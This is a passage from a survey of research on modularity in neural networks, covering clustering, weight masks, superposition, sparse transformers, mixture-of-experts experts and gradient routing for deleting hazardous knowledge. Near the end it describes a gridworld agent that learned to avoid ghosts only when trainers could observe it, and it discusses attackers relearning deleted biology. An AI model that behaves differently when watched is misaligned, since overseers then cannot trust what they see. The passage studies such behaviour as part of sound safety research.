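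A network can score low just because a few of its weights are large and most are tiny, since some division will then avoid cutting the large ones even if they are in random places. The study therefore made 50 copies of each network, shuffled the weights within each layer of the copies, and scored them the same way. If the trained network scores lower than all 50, its clusters depend on where training put the large weights, not just on how many there are.

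### Results by type of network

The table shows some of the results. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, and pruning removes the smallest weights, in this case 90% of them. Lower scores mean clearer clusters.

| Network and training data | Trained network | Shuffled copies | Lower than the shuffled copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 networks |
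| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 networks |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 networks |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 networks |
| VGG, small photographs | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 networks |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 networks |
| VGG-16, large photograph collection | 7.80 | 8.21 | Yes |
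| ResNet-50, large photograph collection | 4.13 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Inception-V3, large photograph collection | 2.91 | 2.94 | Yes |

Fully connected networks reliably had clearer clusters than their shuffled copies. So did the large networks that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, each of which scored lower (more clustered) than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But the small convolutional networks in the table were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, and VGG networks trained on small photographs without dropout or pruning were much less clustered than theirs. Inception-V3 had the lowest score, probably because its designers built it out of parallel branches. Its shuffled copies scored almost as low, so training added very little clustering.

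The clusters were also weak in absolute terms. Before training, the fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of link strength left a typical group. After training with dropout and pruning, about 70% still did. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, acknowledged that trained networks were "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It used four groups instead of twelve. Five of its ten networks trained on small photographs without dropout had weaker clusters than all of their 320 shuffled copies.

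Dropout made the clusters clearer in fully connected networks. This was surprising because dropout can remove any neuron, which should encourage each neuron to rely on many others and so blur the clusters.

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on random noise with random labels to test whether clusters come from learning or just from running the training procedure. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they had no clearer clusters than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all ten had clearer clusters than their copies. So clusters accompany learning, but they need not match any division a person would recognize, since random noise contains no separate tasks.

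Tests with more structured data gave mixed results. One task put two digits side by side and asked for their sum, so it could help for one part of the network to read the left digit and another to read the right. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both digits were always the same, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines scored 7.96, between the 8.88 for digits alone and the 7.36 for lines alone. If separate regions had formed for the two kinds of picture, the networks trained on the mixture should have scored lower than either.

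All these networks classify images or do simple calculations. The scores may not apply to language models, which have a different design and far more to learn.

### Do the parts do distinct jobs?

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether the clusters that this method finds specialize. It disabled them to see how much they mattered, and used feature visualization to see whether the neurons in each one respond to similar things. The clusters showed some specialization compared with random groups of neurons. That is a lower standard than a double dissociation, because a group can matter more than a random one without having a function of its own.

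Another approach is to choose a function and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that grouping neurons can miss how a network is really divided, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights.

One method freezes a trained network's weights and learns a mask that keeps or removes each one. The mask has to preserve performance on one task while keeping as few weights as possible, so the weights it keeps are the part of the network that does that task. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows what the network can do without them.

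Researchers trained one network to add or multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations used mostly different weights in the middle of the network and shared more near the input and output. In another experiment, networks had to add one pair of numbers and then a separate pair. The networks learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing one routine. When the researchers removed the weights that a simple feedforward network used for the first pair, its accuracy fell to 20% on that pair but was still 94% on the second. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, fell to 2% on the first pair and stayed at about 100% on the second.

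Duplication complicates safety work. If a network has learned a dangerous skill twice, someone who removes one copy may wrongly conclude that the skill is gone. Inspecting one copy also reveals little about the other, which may have different faults.

The same study found that image networks contain weights that matter mainly for a single class of object. Without the weights for airplanes, a network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. On tasks with commands such as "jump twice", networks used special weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules covered all of them. Someone who understood how such a network handled "jump" and "twice" separately could still be wrong about how it would handle them together.

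In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the weights behind each step of a single task. In one task, a network had to pick the odd one out of four images. The other three images each showed one shape that was both inside another and touching it. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or memorize what the combination looks like. If it learned them separately, removing the weights for "inside" should leave it able to judge "touching".

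Many networks partly separated the steps. One type of image network seemed to use a small, distinct set of weights to detect contact, while its ability to count shapes was spread more widely. Some of the results were no different from what the same method found in networks with random weights. Masks are a powerful way to search, so they may pick out a useful set of weights even from a network that has learned nothing. Finding one in a trained network therefore proves little without that comparison. Pretraining language models on general text made the separation more consistent, but similar pretraining did not help the image networks.

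Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two larger language models in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. Both are transformers, the network design behind most language models. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. T5 has no such divisions, so the researchers sorted its neurons into groups after training, without changing how the model worked.

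In both models, neurons that were good at telling word senses apart, recognizing facts or performing language tasks were concentrated in particular groups. Disturbing the 3% of groups most relevant to a function reduced performance almost to chance, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. The division into groups largely settled after about 15% of training, while individual neurons took until about 75% to settle. Some neurons were good at both facts and tasks, so even the specialized groups were not exclusive to one function.

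### Specialization in large language models

The best evidence from models of current size comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

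For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the model's answers and selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Han and colleagues tested whether the estimates of what the neurons do were correct. They replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with those neurons' activity on the altered version of the problem, and measured how accuracy changed on all the other tasks.

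| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Interfering with the language neurons produced grammatical mistakes but left most reasoning intact, while interfering with the physical reasoning neurons produced fluent sentences with wrong conclusions, which is close to a double dissociation. The pattern appeared in all six models. It appeared only partly in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. GPT-2 can represent what words about people and objects mean, so differences in vocabulary alone probably don't explain the separation in the six models.

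The separation is much looser than the word "architecture" suggests. Even two tasks in the same domain mostly had different top neurons, and the 3.0% overlap between domains is far above the 0.1% or so expected between random sets of that size. The four kinds of neurons are also mixed together in the same middle and late layers. A 7.9% loss of accuracy on social tasks leaves most of the ability in place, so removing a model's understanding of people would require finding much more than these neurons.

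The domains are also not the ones that matter most for safety. A developer would like to know whether a model's skill at deceiving people, or its knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, is separate from everything else. Deception probably draws on language, social reasoning and planning. Knowledge of nerve agents is part of chemistry, and we can't infer how chemistry is divided from a finding that formal reasoning is separate from grammar.

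Researchers can also use an algorithm to derive the domains. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules, then labeled each module using language models' summaries of the text that activated it. When there were 10 modules, one handled writing, which split into creative, formal and professional writing when there were 20. These groupings may be useful, but the researcher chooses how many there are, and a short label can make a module look more coherent than it is.

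### How features share neurons

Dividing a network by neurons has limits, because one neuron often contributes to several features. A feature is something the network detects or represents, such as the French language or the end of a sentence. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across shared neurons, which researchers call superposition.

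A network with two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far its activity points in that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. If the network treats negative readings as zero, it gets the right answer for all three.

If two features are present together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what it should be. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as with most topics in a large collection of text. A network with thousands of neurons can have many more directions that are nearly at right angles, and any two of them can interfere much less.

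This trade-off makes features harder to separate by neuron. In the example, disabling either neuron damages at least two of the three features, so no group of neurons serves one feature alone, even though each feature has a distinct direction. This is also why Saha and colleagues could separate two functions by direction in a network where disabling neurons had failed to separate them.

Han and colleagues' results don't contradict this. The team looked mainly at the neurons that mattered most for each task, and a small set of specialized neurons can exist alongside many shared ones.

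Networks can superpose computations as well as features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) studied small networks that perform more computations than they have neurons, and treats this as tentative evidence that real models do the same. In one published construction, 64 circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide, as long as only one circuit is active at a time. Examining those neurons one by one would not reveal the 64 circuits.

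### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to get around shared neurons by dividing up the weights. It assumes that a network's weights are the sum of many simpler sets of weights, each of which carries out one mechanism:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ.

A network can be written as a sum of parts in endless ways, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how an early version trained the parts to add up to the original network while using only a few of them on each example. A later version made the parts simpler and learned to predict which ones each example needs.

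Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each table of weights, W, as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece responds to one pattern of incoming activity, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms that share neurons. A leftover term, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

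A second network then predicts how much each piece matters at each point in a text, from 0 to 1. A piece that scores 1 has to stay. Removing all or part of a piece that scores 0 should not change the output, and this must hold for every combination of unimportant pieces. The condition covers every combination because two pieces may cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. Someone who removed them only together would wrongly conclude that neither was doing anything.

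Nobody can test every combination of pieces, so training tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. Further penalties favour using few pieces at a time and each piece rarely.

The model ended up with about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one point in a text. With 205 pieces, an inspector has only about 21,000 possible pairs to consider, compared with about 50 million for all 10,000. Many pieces had recognizable functions. For example, two of them together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

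Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found there typically spanned several heads, so the divisions formed in training did not match the ones designers had built in.

With all the pieces of the decomposition in place, the model's prediction error was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the pieces that the method marked as important at each point, the error was 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Much of what the model learned in the remaining 88% must therefore depend on pieces that the method marked as unimportant. That could include the subtler abilities a safety inspector would most want to know about.

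The search for damaging combinations exposed a bigger weakness. After 20 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions by 0.83, on a measure where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the figure was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not at all robust at that point, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. An explanation that holds when pieces are removed at random may be enough for learning how a model forms sentences, but it does not justify claiming that nothing else in the network could affect a dangerous decision.

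They also compared their pieces with transcoders, an older method that imitates a network's layers with simpler functions. With each method trained in its usual way, the pieces reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they compared the methods across a range of training objectives, although the pieces held up better than transcoders when the test differed from the training.

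Bushnaq and colleagues used what they had learned to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. This is the kind of repair that modularity is supposed to make possible. Sun and Guyon point out that such edits can succeed only where one subtask can change without disturbing the others. One successful edit to a tiny model shows that such subtasks exist, but not how common they are. The smallest model that Han and colleagues studied is more than 350 times larger than the one edited here.

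### Why modules might form

One explanation comes from research on how modules evolve in biology. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules form when goals keep changing but are made of the same subproblems. Suppose an animal first needs to react only when it sees food on both its left and its right, and later when it sees food on either side. If it has separate detectors for left and right, only the step that combines them has to change, whereas an animal with a single detector that mixes the two sides has to start again.

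Different texts share many subproblems. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, an example from Han and colleagues, requires grammar and several kinds of reasoning. The same grammar helps with a recipe, so a network that kept grammar separate could use it for both. But a language model is trained on a mixture of all these texts from the start, rather than switching from one goal to another. The experiments of Csordás and colleagues also count against this explanation, since their networks did not share one addition routine between two identical problems.

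They suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse a routine, a network has to carry numbers to it from different places without altering them, but the weights that carry information also transform it, so learning the routine again is easier. Transformers can move information around with attention, which may help, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) offered a different explanation. They argued that biological networks become modular because they are under pressure to keep connections few. Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, so it helps to place neurons that work together near each other. Ordinary training applies no such pressure, but pruning does, and Filan and colleagues used pruning partly for this reason.

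Their results only partly support the idea. On handwritten digits, pruning lowered the scores of fully connected networks from 10.02 to 8.88, and the arrangement of the remaining weights favored clustering more than chance would. In small convolutional networks, pruning produced no clusters beyond those in shuffled copies. A penalty on the total size of the weights should have a similar effect to pruning. When the researchers combined the penalty with pruning in fully connected networks, the trained networks scored 10.06 and their shuffled copies scored 2.72, so training had arranged the few remaining weights in a way that made the network harder to divide into clusters.

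Han and colleagues also conclude that energy costs can't be necessary for neurons to specialize. Some neuroscientists think brain regions specialize because active neurons use energy, so a brain saves energy if each task uses only a few of them. But a language model's neurons specialize even though nothing in its training penalizes having many active neurons. Energy costs might still be necessary for the stronger separation found in brains, where a specialized function often has its own location.

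A network's capacity probably also affects whether modules form. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of an image were rearranged, and froze the weights that each task used. New tasks mostly used free weights while any remained, and started sharing weights only when those ran out. One would expect superposition when a network has more to store than it can keep separate, and foundation models probably have far more than that.

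## Training neural networks to have separable parts

Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping its abilities separate, so designers who want separable parts have to change the training. Some want parts whose function people can understand, and others want parts they can delete to remove a dangerous skill. Deleting a part that nobody understands is still useful if it contains all of the skill, but an understandable part may be impossible to delete without breaking the rest of the network.

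### Penalties on connections

A designer can discourage links between groups of neurons by adding a penalty for them to the error that training reduces. Filan and colleagues could not easily penalize the normalized cut itself, because it depends on which group each neuron belongs to, and neurons switch groups abruptly. They needed a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and found one in the matrix

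L = I − D⁻¹A.

A lists the strength of the link between every pair of neurons, D lists the total strength of the links at each neuron, and I is the identity matrix. L has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, which reflect its structure. The smallest is always 0. The second smallest is also 0 if the network consists of two unconnected pieces, and it is small if only weak links join them. In the earlier example of four neurons, with strong links of 0.9 and weak ones of 0.1, the second eigenvalue is 0.2, and it rises to 1.0 if all the links are equal. In larger networks, a low second eigenvalue guarantees that some fairly clean division exists.

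Filan and colleagues trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. These networks divided more cleanly than ten trained without the penalty and were almost as accurate. But eigenvalues take a long time to compute for large networks, so the networks had only three hidden layers of 64 neurons and received images of 7 × 7 pixels.

Another method takes less compute because it changes only the starting weights and then trains the network as usual. It randomly assigns each neuron one of *c* tags, multiplies links between different tags by a number β below 1, and multiplies links within a tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and β = 0.5, links between different tags become half as strong and links within a tag become 2.5 times as strong, which leaves the average strength unchanged.

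Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalized long connections instead. They placed the neurons of each layer in a row and gave every connection a cost of

log((d − s)|w| + 1),

where *w* is the weight, *d* is the distance between the two neurons and *s* adjusts how much distance matters compared with size. Because of the logarithm, one large weight costs less than two smaller ones with the same total, so training tends to eliminate connections rather than shrink them all. The training program also swapped the positions of neurons within a layer when this lowered the cost.

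The networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, controlled an agent on a small grid. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting any of three moving obstacles. As the penalty grew, one module came to control horizontal movement and another vertical movement. Soligo and colleagues checked what the modules did by altering their weights and watching how the agent behaved. The agent's success rate fell moderately.

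With the strongest penalties, the modules became fully independent in the obstacle tasks, and the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal rather than the obstacles. This is probably because an obstacle is in the way only if it is close in both directions, and neither module could detect that alone.

As in Béna and Goodman's toy networks, separating a network's parts structurally may not make them specialize in different functions. Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that discouraged clusters from interacting. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty made circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialized.

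### Setting most weights to zero

OpenAI researchers limited connections much more drastically. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

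The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, whichever had opened it. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch, then trained the switches to leave as few parts on as possible while the model still did the task. Switching a part off fixed it at its average activity.

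The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely reduced performance.

The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later layer finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

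Understanding a second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake that nobody had seen. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction shows that their understanding of the circuit was at least partly correct.

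Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They concluded that training an interpretable frontier model this way would be infeasible.

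Even the small models were not fully readable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The parts of the bracket circuit had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. A safety inspector often won't know the task, because the dangerous behavior may be one nobody has thought of.

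A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging on this point. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models might also help people interpret ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest doing this for a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model. So far they have tried the bridges on two simple tasks.

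### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which means they are already divided into sub-networks, called experts. Developers adopted the design to save computation, since a router leaves most of the experts idle at any moment. If one expert handled medicine and another law, as the name suggests, developers would already have interpretable parts in full-sized models without extra work.

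Some researchers found experts in mixture-of-experts models that favored particular subjects, while others found that routing followed superficial features such as the identity of the token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that an expert typically does a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

They also found that neurons inside experts were easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary networks. They tested how well single neurons in 12 models indicated whether each of 58 concepts was present. Expert neurons did better, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. The comparison favors experts somewhat, because they picked the best neuron from every expert in the model and tested it only on tokens that the router sent to that expert. But a mixture of experts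 also did better than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, so having more neurons to choose from doesn't fully explain the advantage.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert contributes instead of how often the router chooses it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a small selection from a long list of features, in this case about a million. The output of a layer is the sum of its experts' outputs *u*, each multiplied by a router weight *g*, so the activity of a feature divides exactly among the experts:

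f = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b.

Here *w* is the pattern that the feature responds to and *b* is a constant. Suppose one expert has a router weight of 0.3, but its output *u* barely matches the pattern, with *w · u* = 0.5. Another has a router weight of only 0.2 but a match of 5. The first contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so judging by router weight alone would wrongly rank the first expert higher.

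They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token. For more than half of the features, exactly one expert contributed a fifth or more of the activity. In the layer that Zhuo and colleagues studied most closely, one expert mostly handled features related to the programming language Java, another the code for web pages, and another geography and weather. Geometry had a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials.

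These labels describe the most common themes among an expert's features, and the published percentages imply an average of about 9,000 features per expert in that layer. A "Java expert" may therefore also do many things unrelated to Java.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found evidence of this in two other models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics. An expert's features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features had been assigned to experts at random.

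Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons experts might combine unrelated subjects. One is superposition, which works best for subjects that rarely occur together. The other is that developers usually train the router to use all the experts equally. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router can do that only by sending medical text to every expert.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. In six models, they identified the neurons that mattered most for each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. So the models do separate subjects, but the neurons for one subject are spread across experts that also serve others. On average, 13%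 to 23% of the experts held more than their share of the neurons specific to a subject, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons.

An expert is therefore a poor unit to delete. Removing every expert that favored medicine would leave at least a sixth of the specifically medical neurons in place and damage whatever else those experts did. The same problem recurs in each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers. Developers who want a removable part have to decide what goes into it before training begins.

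### Confining a subject to a part that can be deleted

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how changing each weight would affect the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these gradients depending on the training example, so that chosen data could change only chosen parts of the network.

The researchers first tried to remove the topic of forests from a model with 28 million parameters that wrote children's stories. A fifth of the training stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added extra neurons to the network, routed what it learned from those stories into the new neurons, and deleted them after training. They then trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage. The deletion removed the topic but also made the model worse at ordinary stories, especially when more text had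 been routed to the extra neurons.

In a more realistic test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and confined what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error on virology by 1.69, but its error on ordinary web text rose even more, by 1.94. The researchers had to retrain the model on ordinary text before it was useful again. After this retraining and further training on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This is good evidence that the deletion affected virology more, although it also affected ordinary text.

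Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a cleaner version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

An automatic classifier first labeled the articles by subject, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each block of the network, the researchers then reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.

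During training, the whole network read each biology article, but only the reserved part could change in response. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. On the remaining articles, they trained the network normally. In symbols, the change to a weight θ after reading text *x* was

change in θ ∝ −m(x) × (gradient of the error),

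where *m* was 0 for weights outside the reserved part when *x* was a biology article, and 1 otherwise. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

They tested what the model had lost by measuring how well it predicted biology articles, articles on related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. Its predictions of biology articles became substantially worse. On other general subjects, it performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation.

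### Missing and wrong labels

Gradient routing is useful mainly because labels are never perfect. If they were, a developer could leave all the dangerous text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Filtering with it would discard over 8% of the training data. A less aggressive filter would keep more of the harmless text, but also more of the hazardous text.

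Cloud and colleagues noticed that gradient routing partly corrects for missing labels, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned about viruses from labeled examples, that part also helps predict unlabeled text about viruses. The rest of the network then makes fewer mistakes on that text, so it learns less from it. In their story model, gradient routing removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some labels were missing.

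Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network still learns despite this effect. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabeled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of less than 1%. A filter that removes only the labeled text lets the model learn from all the unlabeled text, so its leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

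In this experiment, the method still left the model worse at English than a model trained on filtered data. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was roughly as good as the other model's after 80% of its training.

Wikipedia was a harder test, because an article about medicine can contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that removed only articles labeled as biology, and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. At the related subjects, it was better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Some of the biology in the medical articles had apparently gone into the reserved part.

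### One model with several removable modules

A virologist may need knowledge that a developer doesn't want to give every customer. If the developer controlled access by filtering the training data, it would have to train a separate model for each group of customers. Roland and colleagues instead trained one model with a shared core and several small modules, each of which learned from a different kind of text. The developer can switch modules on or off for each customer, so four modules allow 16 combinations.

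The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four kinds of text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized software. Each score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a text equally well, so a score of 1 means no loss. The modular model used a fifth of the total training of five separately filtered models, performed about as well as they did on the subjects it was supposed to keep, and lost about as much on the others.

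The difference was larger when half of the training text had no labels. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. The 0.60 overstates how much the modular model still knows about a deleted subject such as virology, because most of what a model needs to predict a sentence about viruses is ordinary English, which the core has to know anyway. The score also doesn't measure whether the model could still answer the few questions that matter.

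A simpler alternative to gradient routing is to train a model on harmless text and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject. When all the labels were correct, this worked about as well as Roland and colleagues' method. It did worse when half the labels were missing, because the shared model was trained on the unlabeled virology text, and performance usually dropped when several add-ons were active at once. A developer who has good labels and needs to support few combinations of subjects might reasonably choose the add-ons.

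### Separating behavior from behavior

Removing knowledge limits what people can do with a model, but does little to change what the model tends to do on its own. Cloud and colleagues studied behavior in one small experiment, where an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. The trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when they would be able to see.

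In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid where it could reach a diamond or a ghost. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for reaching either one when the trainers couldn't see which it had reached, and penalized it for reaching a ghost when they could. The agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to go to nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing, the trainers used the observed cases to teach one module to find diamonds and another to find ghosts, then used only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

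The approach is attractive because it requires only enough clear examples of bad behavior to train a module, not the detection of every instance. It is much harder to say what would count as a clear example for a language model that might deceive people, because an honest explanation and a deceptive one may use nearly the same skills, whereas a diamond and a ghost are different destinations. Cloud and colleagues also point out that the agent must still behave sensibly after the module is deleted, which won't always happen.

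### How close this is to leading models

No one has shown that readable or removable parts work in a leading model. The readable circuits come from models with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mixture-of-experts models are much larger and are used commercially, but their experts are only partly readable.

Work on removal has progressed further. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deletion gave results close to those of filtering the training data at every size. The gap between the models' performance on retained and removed capabilities widened with size. That trend is encouraging, but they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their settings. The largest model in Han and colleagues' study of natural specialization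 was about 25 times bigger than the largest model in this one.

Companies also train models further before selling them, so that they follow instructions and carry out tasks. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation. Zhou and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence that the separation might survive. In three families of ordinary mixture-of-experts models, later training barely changed how neurons ranked in importance for each kind of text. However, nobody had confined anything to those neurons. Rewarding a model for solving biology problems would also put direct pressure on the core to learn biology.

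A developer would also have to accept a more complicated training process. Roland and colleagues admit that this would take significant effort and that leading companies may prefer to avoid it.

### Rebuilding a deleted skill

Someone who obtains a model's weights can try to teach it the missing subject again. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text this took after using their method, either of the two filters, or RMU, which is meant to make an already trained model forget.

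| How the model lost its biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two thirds as much text as learning it the first time. After RMU it took less than a tenth as much, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. The masked model resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

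Deletion can be about as good as never having taught the subject, but no better. A determined group could collect 92 million tokens of text, roughly 700 long books, and cheaply train a small model on them. Roland and colleagues assumed an attacker with only about half a million tokens. They expect that somebody with much more text or computing power could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model.

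Part of a dangerous skill may also remain because it overlaps with useful knowledge. Much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Deleting only the text about weapons leaves most of that biology in the model, but deleting the biology too would leave the model unable to help with medicine. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap this much. Cloud and colleagues hope only that gradient routing will reduce the amount of useful knowledge lost for each dangerous skill removed.

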